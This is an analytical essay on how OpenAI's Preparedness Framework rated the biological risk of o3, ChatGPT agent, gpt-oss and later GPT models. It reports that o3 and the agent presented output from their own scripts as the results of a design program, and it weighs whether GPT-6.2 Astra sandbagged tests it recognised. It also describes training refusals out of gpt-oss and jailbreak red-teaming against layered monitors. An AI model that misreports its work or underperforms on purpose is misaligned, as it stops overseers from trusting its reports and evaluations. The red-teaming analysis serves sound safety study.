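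Their main reasons are that written tests miss the tacit knowledge people gain from hands-on practice and barely measure access to laboratories. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for replacing tests that lack a sound theoretical basis with realistic, clearly controlled experiments. But Ho and Berg didn't find these objections decisive. Virologists don't seem to consider manual skill a much bigger obstacle than others, and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

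Ho and Berg also questioned ProtocolQA, the test on which o3 looked weakest. It uses published protocols with artificial errors inserted, and they doubted that these errors resemble the mistakes people really make. An attacker could also look up the correct protocol. These objections weaken the most reassuring result in the o3 card, because a model that is poor at finding planted errors may still be good at giving a novice the help they need. They also make o3's improvement on the test weaker evidence of danger.

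Ho and Berg observe that a poor score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous. By the time of o3, models were scoring well on most of them, so the tests could no longer rule out High, and they had never been able to confirm it. The classification then depended on how OpenAI should handle that uncertainty.

Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. Ho and Berg considered this largely justified, and regarded Anthropic's threshold as similar to OpenAI's High. At the time of their review, o3 had the highest VCT score of any model. OpenAI kept it below High because nobody had shown that it could enable novices, which Anthropic did not require before acting on Opus 4.

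Version 2 leaves room for either approach. OpenAI wrote that it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and takes that uncertainty into account, but it didn't specify how much doubt is enough to treat a model as High. Read literally, the definition supports the decision on o3, since it requires a model to enable novices and no test had shown this. But the lack of such a result doesn't establish that o3 was safely below the threshold.

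OpenAI didn't change o3's level after the VCT results. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was "expecting some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices perform harmless stand-in tasks. Those studies could directly test the missing half of the definition, but o3 had already been available for two months.

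### Each model under the other text

Neither deep research nor o3 would have been likely to reach a more restrictive level under the other version of the Preparedness Framework. The case for this conclusion is stronger for deep research than for o3.

| Clause | Deep research under version 2 | o3 under the beta |
|---|---|---|
| Help for experts with known threats | No longer counts | Medium |
| Help for novices | "On the cusp," so below High | "On the cusp," so below High |
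| Novel threats | Count only toward Critical, and no scenario came close to it | Count toward High, and OpenAI reported no test |
| Baseline | 2021 tools, so the uplift is larger | Undated, so the uplift is smaller if earlier chatbots count |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | No longer affect the level | Affect the level, and OpenAI reported no test |
| Likely result | Below High | Medium |

Deep research would probably have stayed below High under version 2, because OpenAI stated there that none of its models, including this one, yet posed severe biological risks. The finding that it helped experts with known threats would not have changed that, and the novelty tests gave no reason to consider Critical.

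The change of baseline makes this less certain. OpenAI never measured how much deep research helped novices compared with the tools of 2021. Its best evidence is the experts' judgment that the average novice would not be "fully enabled," but version 2 doesn't specify an average novice. If deep research enabled only the most able tenth of novices, that judgment would still be correct, and whether the model was High would depend on the minimum share of novices it had to enable, which OpenAI's definition doesn't give.

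The o3 model would almost certainly have reached at least Medium under the beta, because OpenAI credited it with the same help to experts that had made o1 and deep research Medium. It would probably not have met the beta's access condition for High, which requires that a model enable people with basic training, since OpenAI described o3 as close to providing meaningful help.

The case for keeping o3 below High is weakest on novelty. Under the beta framework, o3 would have been High if it enabled an expert to develop even a weak novel threat. Deep research had already improved on o1 at this kind of task, and the finished o3 did considerably better than deep research on ProtocolQA. Perhaps o3 was also better at turning a novel idea into a feasible one. This is speculation, because ProtocolQA tests troubleshooting, which is a different skill from design, but the public evidence for o3 doesn't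 rule it out. OpenAI removed the novel-threat condition from the High threshold the day before it published o3's system card, so it didn't have to address whether o3 met it.

OpenAI could still have released o3 with a High score for novelty if the model's refusals had brought its post-mitigation score down to Medium. But if the Safety Advisory Group had given no credit for refusals, as with o1's biological score, the beta would have barred the release. Either way, OpenAI would have had to strengthen its security against theft of the model.

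Apart from this possibility, the revision affected what OpenAI disclosed about the two models more than how it classified them. For deep research, OpenAI published a grade for CBRN, a test of novel threats and a finding that the model couldn't meaningfully assist with nuclear or radiological weapons, but it published none of these for o3, even though it considered both models equally close to helping novices.

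### o3 as the yardstick for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. Refusals offer little protection because users can train them away, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights once people have copied them. OpenAI therefore had to ask how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with OpenAI's training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero. They then trained it to browse the web and gave it extra practice on biology questions, including a set aimed at its weakness in debugging laboratory protocols.

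OpenAI compared a modified gpt-oss with a helpful-only o3. It had placed o3 below High, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better should also be below High. The modified model beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test, but it did worse on the other internal biology tests and fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, including the VCT, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

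OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High even after the additional training. Wallace and colleagues presented their study as one input to that decision, alongside threat models and available safeguards.

The comparison is only as reliable as o3's classification. OpenAI had said in the o3 card that its models were on the cusp of High, so a modified gpt-oss that matched o3 on SecureBio's tests was presumably on the cusp as well. If the Safety Advisory Group had misjudged o3, it would probably have made the same mistake about gpt-oss. OpenAI could respond to a mistake about o3 by adding safeguards or restricting access, but it could not do this for gpt-oss.

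A result in the gpt-oss study also makes o3 look more capable than its system card did. During the additional training, gpt-oss surpassed the human expert score on written questions from Gryphon Scientific, apparently the same long questions that OpenAI had used for o3. Wallace and colleagues found that o3 did better than the modified gpt-oss on this test, so the helpful-only o3 must have beaten the experts too, unless gpt-oss's score fell before its training ended. The April card gives no human score for these questions.

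OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open model already scored as well as the modified version of gpt-oss, or nearly as well. On SecureBio's tests, the modified version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

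This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one more release, but it uses the kind of moving baseline that version 2 excludes from its definition of High. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 has a similar drawback, since it shows which model is more capable but not how much either would help a novice with only 2021 tools. By the time it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had a nearer reference point on the other side of the threshold in ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3 that it had begun treating as High in July.

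## ChatGPT agent, treated as High in July 2025

On 18 June 2025, two months after placing o3 below High, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. It worried that such models might help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats, or help highly skilled people create weapons. It argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection is enough. It admitted that its capability tests depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. OpenAI said it would add safeguards without waiting for the results of its planned novice studies, and it had already built early versions of them into o3.

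Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted the company as saying its protections needed "near perfection," with human monitors quickly catching whatever automated detection missed.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the o3 family that can research a question over many steps, operate a web browser, run code and read a user's connected files. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical threats. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), it was the first OpenAI product to receive that classification.

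### The biology tests

OpenAI repeated the four automated tests from the o3 card and again put most exact scores in charts, so several entries below are ranges. The last three rows come from SecureBio, which tried selected questions by hand.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | o3 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage | None given |
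| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models | Above 40% | Average 40% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | Best of the models, but below 42% | Below 42% | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63–80% | 63–80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 10 easier and 15 hard questions | Answered the easier ones, failed the hard ones | Same pattern | At least one expert answered each |
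| Two private tests of laboratory knowledge, 20 questions | Lower than o3 | Higher than the agent | At least one expert answered each |
| World-Class Biology, 10 questions | 4 correct | 1.5 correct on average | None given |

In April, OpenAI had plotted a ProtocolQA score of 43% for the unrestricted o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. In July, it reported a lower score for o3 because it had done more to remove answers that a browsing model could look up. Some of o3's apparent lead over deep research therefore came from contamination.

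Eight people from SecureBio used a helpful-only version of the agent. They found it about as good as o3, except on tasks that require finding and combining several sources, where it was better. The clearest example is World-Class Biology, a set of ten questions. If the agent had o3's 15% chance of answering each one correctly, it would get four or more right only about 5% of the time. But SecureBio had picked questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, and selecting questions that one model fails tends to make any other model look better by comparison.

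The low scores on the two private tests aren't very reassuring, because they probably reflect a temporary fault in the product as well as the limits of the model. During SecureBio's testing, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning.

The agent had mixed results on computer tasks. It designed DNA fragments perfectly in nearly every run. It partly succeeded at a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But it couldn't install or run a biological design program, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the program's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

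Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours testing the agent. They found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. The virologists could also ask for background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

OpenAI separately invited seven biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It approached expert level on knowledge questions but was weaker when it had to carry out actions. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, because they already have laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts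 were most concerned about a resourceful, persistent novice.

Signature Science's specialists returned to novel threats, which OpenAI had not covered in the o3 card. They rated none of their sessions with the agent Critical and found no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

### The burden of proof

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High classification as a precaution, reasoning that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that the agent was slightly better. Recent improvements that might each look minor could together move a model past the threshold.

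OpenAI had changed how it handled doubt about whether a model met the definition of High, though the definition itself had not changed since April. Suppose the threshold is a 10-percentage-point increase in novices' success rate, and the evidence suggests that a model raises the rate by somewhere between 2 and 15 points. Because the true figure could be on either side of 10, a company that must show that the model crosses the threshold will place it below High, while one that must rule out a crossing will treat it as High.

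In April, OpenAI had kept o3 below High although no published test ruled High out. By July's standard, o3 should probably have been High too. The argument about small steps explains why OpenAI didn't wait for a dramatic jump, but not why it treated ChatGPT agent as High and not o3. OpenAI may also have considered whether its safeguards were ready, since treating a model as High is easier once the protections are in place, but it did not give this as a reason.

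Version 2 doesn't mention treating a model as High without a finding that it has crossed the threshold, though its reference to "holistic judgment" could allow this. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It adds that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them doesn't show that a model has reached it. The framework gives treating models this way as an example of what OpenAI has done, but doesn't commit the company to doing it every time.

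The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, praised the decision in *Risky Business*, calling classification without definitive evidence the kind of precaution that new technologies need. Anthropic had used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

One drawback is that readers can now learn less about the model from the label. Fortune explained that High "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. The definition does require that, but OpenAI did not claim it about the agent. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted OpenAI's caveat but also observed that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the caveat almost word for word for the next model in the series.

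### Four wordings of one threshold

OpenAI described High in several ways that summer, none of them identical to the definition in version 2.

| Source | Who gets help | What help | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful assistance, compared with 2021 tools, that enables | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| June post | Novices with "basic relevant training" | Meaningful assistance that enables | Creating biological or chemical threats |
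| Agent card, on the decision | A novice | Meaningful help | Creating "severe biological harm" |
| Agent card, on the threat model | Novices | Uplift | Acquiring or creating, and deploying, known biological threats |

The wording OpenAI used to explain its decision could be stricter or looser than the definition. If OpenAI meant "severe harm" on the scale defined in version 2, a model that helped someone make a small quantity of a known toxin would not qualify. But "help" is a weaker requirement than "enables."

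All three restatements omit the 2021 baseline, and OpenAI made little use of it in its tests. SecureBio compared the agent with o3, and the seven experts compared it with whatever models and resources they knew. Only a quiz for novices, which OpenAI ran to check its safeguards, had a control condition without a language model. The restatements were probably shorthand for the definition, and they didn't affect the agent's level because OpenAI wasn't claiming that the agent met any of them. They would matter if OpenAI had to defend a decision to keep a strong model below High.

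Before launch, OpenAI also put safeguards in place against a danger that High doesn't cover. The outside experts who helped with its threat model were concerned that the agent might help other experts create, modify and deploy known threats. That danger resembles the Medium level in the 2023 beta framework.

### What OpenAI must do for a High model

Under version 2, OpenAI can deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its staff first list the plausible ways the harm could happen. They choose safeguards for each one, decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness, and set a level it has to reach. The results and an estimate of the remaining risk go into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, or ask for more testing or stronger protection.

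For misuse, the report can rest on any of three claims: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that OpenAI gives access only to people it trusts.

This procedure replaced the beta's method of running the capability tests again on the safeguarded model. Suppose an unrestricted model answers 70 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, and the released version answers 2 because it refuses the rest. Repeating the test would make the released version look almost harmless, although someone with a working jailbreak might still get 70 correct answers. It can also miss safeguards outside the model, such as banning a user after several suspicious requests. Testing each safeguard separately addresses both problems but no longer produces a grade that OpenAI can compare with a fixed limit.

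OpenAI published the following results for the agent. "Dual-use" requests are those that could serve either legitimate research or weapons work.

| Safeguard | How it works | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model refuses weapons requests and gives only general answers to dual-use ones | Safe responses to 87.9% of hard prompts from biologists and 96.9% of adversarial prompts resembling real use; o4-mini scored 77.9% and 90.5% |
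| Topic classifier | A fast model picks out anything about biology | Caught 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of its flags were correct |
| Reasoning monitor | A slower model reads what the classifier flagged and can block it | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a hard test set; 64.7% of its flags were correct |
| Account enforcement | Software and human reviewers look for misuse, ban users and may contact the police | Reviewers banned the accounts of everyone active in a two-day red-teaming trial |
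| Repairs after launch | OpenAI pays selected researchers for jailbreaks and fixes the ones it finds | No figures |
| Protection against theft | Access controls, monitoring and restrictions on moving data out | No figures |

OpenAI was also building a program to give vetted researchers in biodefense and the life sciences more detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking weapons requests.

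If these layers fail independently, their combined failure rate can be roughly estimated. On the hard prompts, the model gives an unsafe response 12.1% of the time. The system blocks that response only if the classifier and the monitor both work, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80. About 0.121 × 0.20 ≈ 2.4% of attempts would therefore succeed, and someone who made 30 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

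The real figure could be higher, because a prompt that fools the model may also fool the monitor, or lower, because the monitor checks user messages and tool calls as well as final answers. OpenAI also measured the layers on different sets of prompts, some of which it chose because they had defeated an earlier monitor. Still, these numbers fall well short of "near perfection," which makes the bans important. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent probing, and one useful answer would not be enough.

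The greatest threat to this defense is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. The institute had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policies. Sixteen biologists with red-teaming experience made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the problems or judged the content permissible. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. It warned that the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, and that this could be a single point of failure. It still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had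 tested.

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover another universal jailbreak after launch. It judged the risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who look for them may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to learn of public ones quickly. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that OpenAI hosts and can change at any time. But the system card doesn't give the performance level that most safeguards had to reach, so readers can't tell whether any of them narrowly passed.

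A blog post titled *ChatGPT Agent* points out two other omissions. OpenAI didn't say whether its security met the High standard that version 2 requires, though the post calls that standard too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. The card also doesn't discuss safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful ends. In version 2, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a possible response once a model has High capabilities in any category.

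### Evidence from people without training

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent with novices, but only with safeguards in place. Contractors with backgrounds in science and technology, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes, each on making a different known biological agent. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
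|---|---|---|---|
| A toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| A bacterium | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI's confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 9 points either way on the toxin quiz and 12 on the bacterium quiz. OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but they don't exclude a smaller benefit. They also don't show what the agent could do for a novice who got around its safeguards, which is the ability that the High threshold describes.

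The best evidence on that ability came later, from a laboratory trial already under way when OpenAI released the agent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). About half studied biological subjects, a third other sciences or engineering, and the rest the humanities or other fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well.

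The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no protocols or technical instruction, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Assessors graded the samples without knowing which group they came from.

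The internet group had no chatbots or AI summaries in search results, which makes the comparison unusually close to version 2's baseline of 2021 tools. The other group could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the companies' safety classifiers. OpenAI's models included o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions, from 7 August. ChatGPT agent isn't on the list of models, but o3 is closely related to it.

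The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close (P = 0.059) and was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The language model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

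The trial was too small for its main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

Hong and colleagues therefore ran a further analysis after the trial, one they had not registered in advance. They used a Bayesian model to pool the results of all five tasks while allowing for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%.

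For the three core tasks together, the estimated success rate was 1.32 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's rate was 6.6%, so this implies a rate of about 9%, with a plausible range of 5% to 16%. OpenAI has never said whether an increase of 2 percentage points, or even 9, would count as meaningful.

If OpenAI had to show that a model crosses the High threshold, this trial would be a good reason to classify models like o3 below it. The trial doesn't rule out High, because a modest benefit is likely and a doubling is possible. OpenAI's precaution in July was therefore defensible, even given this later evidence. But the trial makes very large effects unlikely for that summer's models, so the precaution probably prevented less harm than strong scores on written tests would suggest.

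The results also complicate OpenAI's earlier argument that a lack of hands-on skill protects against novices. People usually learn cell culture from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned it without a teacher or a chatbot. Over 90% of participants in both groups still failed to complete the full sequence.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, but might have more time, more practice with language models or better tools than the participants. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and noted that newer systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that hindered participants.

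### The agent under the beta

The agent's score under the beta depends at least as much on the burden of proof as on the wording. The table shows how the agent, without its safeguards, scores under both standards on the evidence available in July 2025.

| Condition in the beta | If OpenAI must show that the agent meets it | If OpenAI must rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Medium: helps experts with known threats | Met | Met |
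| High: enables people with basic training | Not met | Not ruled out |
| High: enables an expert to develop a novel threat | Not met | Unclear |
| Critical: enables anyone to create a known threat | Not met | Probably ruled out, though without a direct test |
| Critical: highly dangerous novel threat | Not met | Probably ruled out |
| Critical: completes the full cycle alone | Not met | Ruled out |

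The basic-training condition gives the same result as version 2. The experts' example of an undergraduate with some biology matches the person in OpenAI's 2023 definition almost exactly, and the experts thought that person would still need practical skills. The agent would therefore be Medium if OpenAI required proof, but High under the precautionary approach it actually applied.

OpenAI published less evidence on novelty for ChatGPT agent than for deep research. In February, it reported that no deep research scenario reached High or Critical. For the agent, it reported only that none reached Critical, so some sessions may have met the beta's lower standard for High.

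The deleted "anyone" condition is harder to settle, because untrained people may be only a few months of study behind people with one introductory course, as thezvi had argued. Even if OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agent enables a student with one such course, it could probably rule out that the agent enables everyone else. "Anyone" suggests that almost any member of the public would succeed, and the experts doubted that even a student would. The later trial supports the experts, since about 95% of the people using language models didn't finish the core tasks, and most of those people had some scientific background.

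A looser reading, under which a few untrained but persistent people would be enough, makes Critical much harder to rule out. The OpenAI quiz came closest to testing such people, but its participants had technical backgrounds and used the safeguarded agent. The trial included people from the humanities, but Hong and colleagues didn't report separately how many of them completed the core tasks. OpenAI deleted the condition before it adopted the precaution, so it didn't have to answer this question.

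Under the beta, OpenAI could have released the agent only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below. OpenAI didn't publish the agent's biology scores with safeguards on, but the quiz results suggest that the released product gave novices little help. That would support a score of Medium or even Low, which would have allowed a public release. If the Safety Advisory Group had given no credit for refusals, as with o1, the score would have stayed at High. The beta suggests restricting deployment to trusted parties as one way to lower such a score.

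The beta's rule would have been easier to satisfy in one respect than the standard OpenAI set itself in July, because it allowed the release of a model rated Medium, which could still have given experts meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI designed the agent's safeguards to prevent that help as well.

A Critical score would have been a much bigger obstacle, because the beta framework's limits would have applied to development as well as release. OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the agent would not begin Critical-level tasks on its own, and the agent's system card contains no such evidence for biology.

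## Models since August 2025 and the Critical level

OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology since ChatGPT agent, and none as Critical. It has given a Critical rating only in cybersecurity, starting with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Model | Date | How OpenAI described the biological level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 | Treated as High |
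| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for approved life science organizations | June 2026 | "Met" the High threshold, but also "treated" as High; below Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Summer 2026 | Treated as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Reaches High, but also "precautionarily treated" as High; not Critical |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, for approved organizations | October 2026 | High, below Critical |
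| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Meet the High threshold |

The wording has become firmer, though not consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the model's tests met the High threshold, then that OpenAI was "treating" the launch as High. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote only that it was treating the models as High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both wordings. The precautionary "treating" wording fits the evidence better, because OpenAI reported no experiment in which Astra enabled novices to do anything and added that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion."

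Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some ChatGPT users who asked about biological weapons and poisons got step-by-step answers that someone with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Following an answer is much easier than making a weapon, so this is stronger evidence that safeguards failed than that GPT-5 met the High definition.

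### The evidence for High

In the Astra card, OpenAI published the indicative biology thresholds missing from the o1 and o3 cards. Astra passed three of the four after an adjustment that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The adjustment is meant to give an upper limit on what the model could do if it never refused.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
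| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology threshold makes the earlier decision on o3 look worse. OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert on SecureBio's questions. In April 2025, o3 had scored 43.8% on what appears to be the same set, so it would have exceeded the threshold easily, yet OpenAI kept it below High.

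On tacit knowledge, Astra passed only because of the adjustment. GPT-Rosalind-6 helps check that adjustment because it has the same weights as Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of these questions, compared with Astra's 29.2%, and scored 78.3%, or 85.0% after adjustment. The underlying ability is therefore probably between 78% and 85%, and Astra's adjusted score of 90% includes some questions it would have got wrong. The 80% threshold falls inside that range, and on a 60-question test it is only one correct answer above 78.3% (48 rather than 47).

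OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both. That would leave the virology test, which Astra passes, and ProtocolQA, on which it still scores slightly below the median PhD scientist's 42%. Astra's results on SecureBio's outside tests were also mixed. It set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding refused questions, but scored 59.2% on World-Class Biology, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. OpenAI had first published 61.6% for Astra on World-Class Biology. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrected the figure in October because Astra had used web search and the models in the comparison had not.

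Models rated High can have very different levels of protection. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

### Can a model help an expert invent a threat?

Under version 2, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector. OpenAI can't safely test this by having someone develop one, so it looks for bottlenecks, which are skills the work would require, such as coming up with creative ideas and designing a pathogen. A model that lacks a necessary skill probably can't give an expert this help.

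OpenAI evaluated Astra with four tests of design-related skills. Three of the tests were new and built on unpublished laboratory data. Each score below is the better of Astra's result and that of a helpful-only version, except for shell packaging, where OpenAI gave a single score.

| Test | What the model does | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell packaging | Studies 5,000 variants of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, then ranks 1,100 more by how well they package | 0.600 (rank correlation) | 0.528 |
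| Protein function | Sees measurements for about half of 411 mutations in a human protein and predicts the rest | 0.60 (share of variation explained) | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | Predicts how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses enter cells, across receptors from 35 mammals | 0.75 (composite score) | 0.45 |
| Virus evolution | Predicts which mutations will appear next in a 30-day experiment with viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 or lower (prediction error) | 12.58 |

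Astra reached none of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on shell packaging, where it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.529). On cell entry it scored barely above Sol's 0.43, and on protein function it scored 0.40, compared with Sol's 0.30.

The thresholds are tentative. OpenAI called them difficult to set and based the three new ones partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It has also changed such thresholds before. In June 2026, OpenAI used a threshold of 50% for a test of identifying which of five proteins binds to a target, and an 80% win rate over a free design program for a test of DNA design. By September, it described its past thresholds for the same tests as 30% and 90%. Neither change affected a rating, since Astra scored 0% on the first test and 11% on the second.

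OpenAI was retiring both tests, and Astra's 0% suggests this was because such a test measures little about a model's knowledge of biology. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%. Astra presumably gave answers of the wrong form, perhaps by naming several proteins, since OpenAI hadn't told it that only one was correct. Some earlier versions of the model had worked this out from the name of a setting in the test software.

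A larger problem is that the model works alone in all these tests. The Critical definition concerns an expert helped by the model, who can discard bad suggestions and supply missing knowledge. Signature Science's sessions with deep research and ChatGPT agent came closer to this definition because specialists took part.

### What OpenAI added for GPT-6.2

OpenAI widened the search in November 2026. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of two exploratory tests:

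- **Bio-Probe** measures whether a model can tell which hypotheses an experiment will support. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not shared publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports it.
- **EUREKA-Bench** asks a model to develop and implement new computational methods for predicting such things as enzyme function and protein stability. OpenAI grades the accuracy of the predictions and the novelty of the method separately.

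Both measure general scientific skill that could be useful for designing threats. Bio-Probe has only 21 results. If a model were scored only on whether it leaned the right way, guessing at random would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time, so only a very good score would be strong evidence of skill.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive ideas about existing and novel threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is reassuring, but the experts were playing an adversary without specialized knowledge and used short, open-ended prompts, while the Critical condition is about experts, who would ask better questions.

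In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi wrote that the model scored slightly lower on the High tests and slightly higher on the Critical ones than GPT-6 Astra. He doubted that it deserved a Critical rating but wasn't confident. His best explanation for the flat results was sandbagging, in which a model recognizes a test and does worse than it could.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes evaluations than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. The flat scores are also surprising given that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called the model the best in the world for scientists and reported a record on an index that includes interpreting real biological data. But there could also be an ordinary explanation, since interpreting data and predicting the effect of a mutation are different skills, and a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

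In version 2, OpenAI listed two responses to sandbagging: find a way of testing that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper limit on the model's real ability. Counting refusals as correct provides such a limit for questions the model declines to answer, but doesn't account for wrong answers it gives on purpose.

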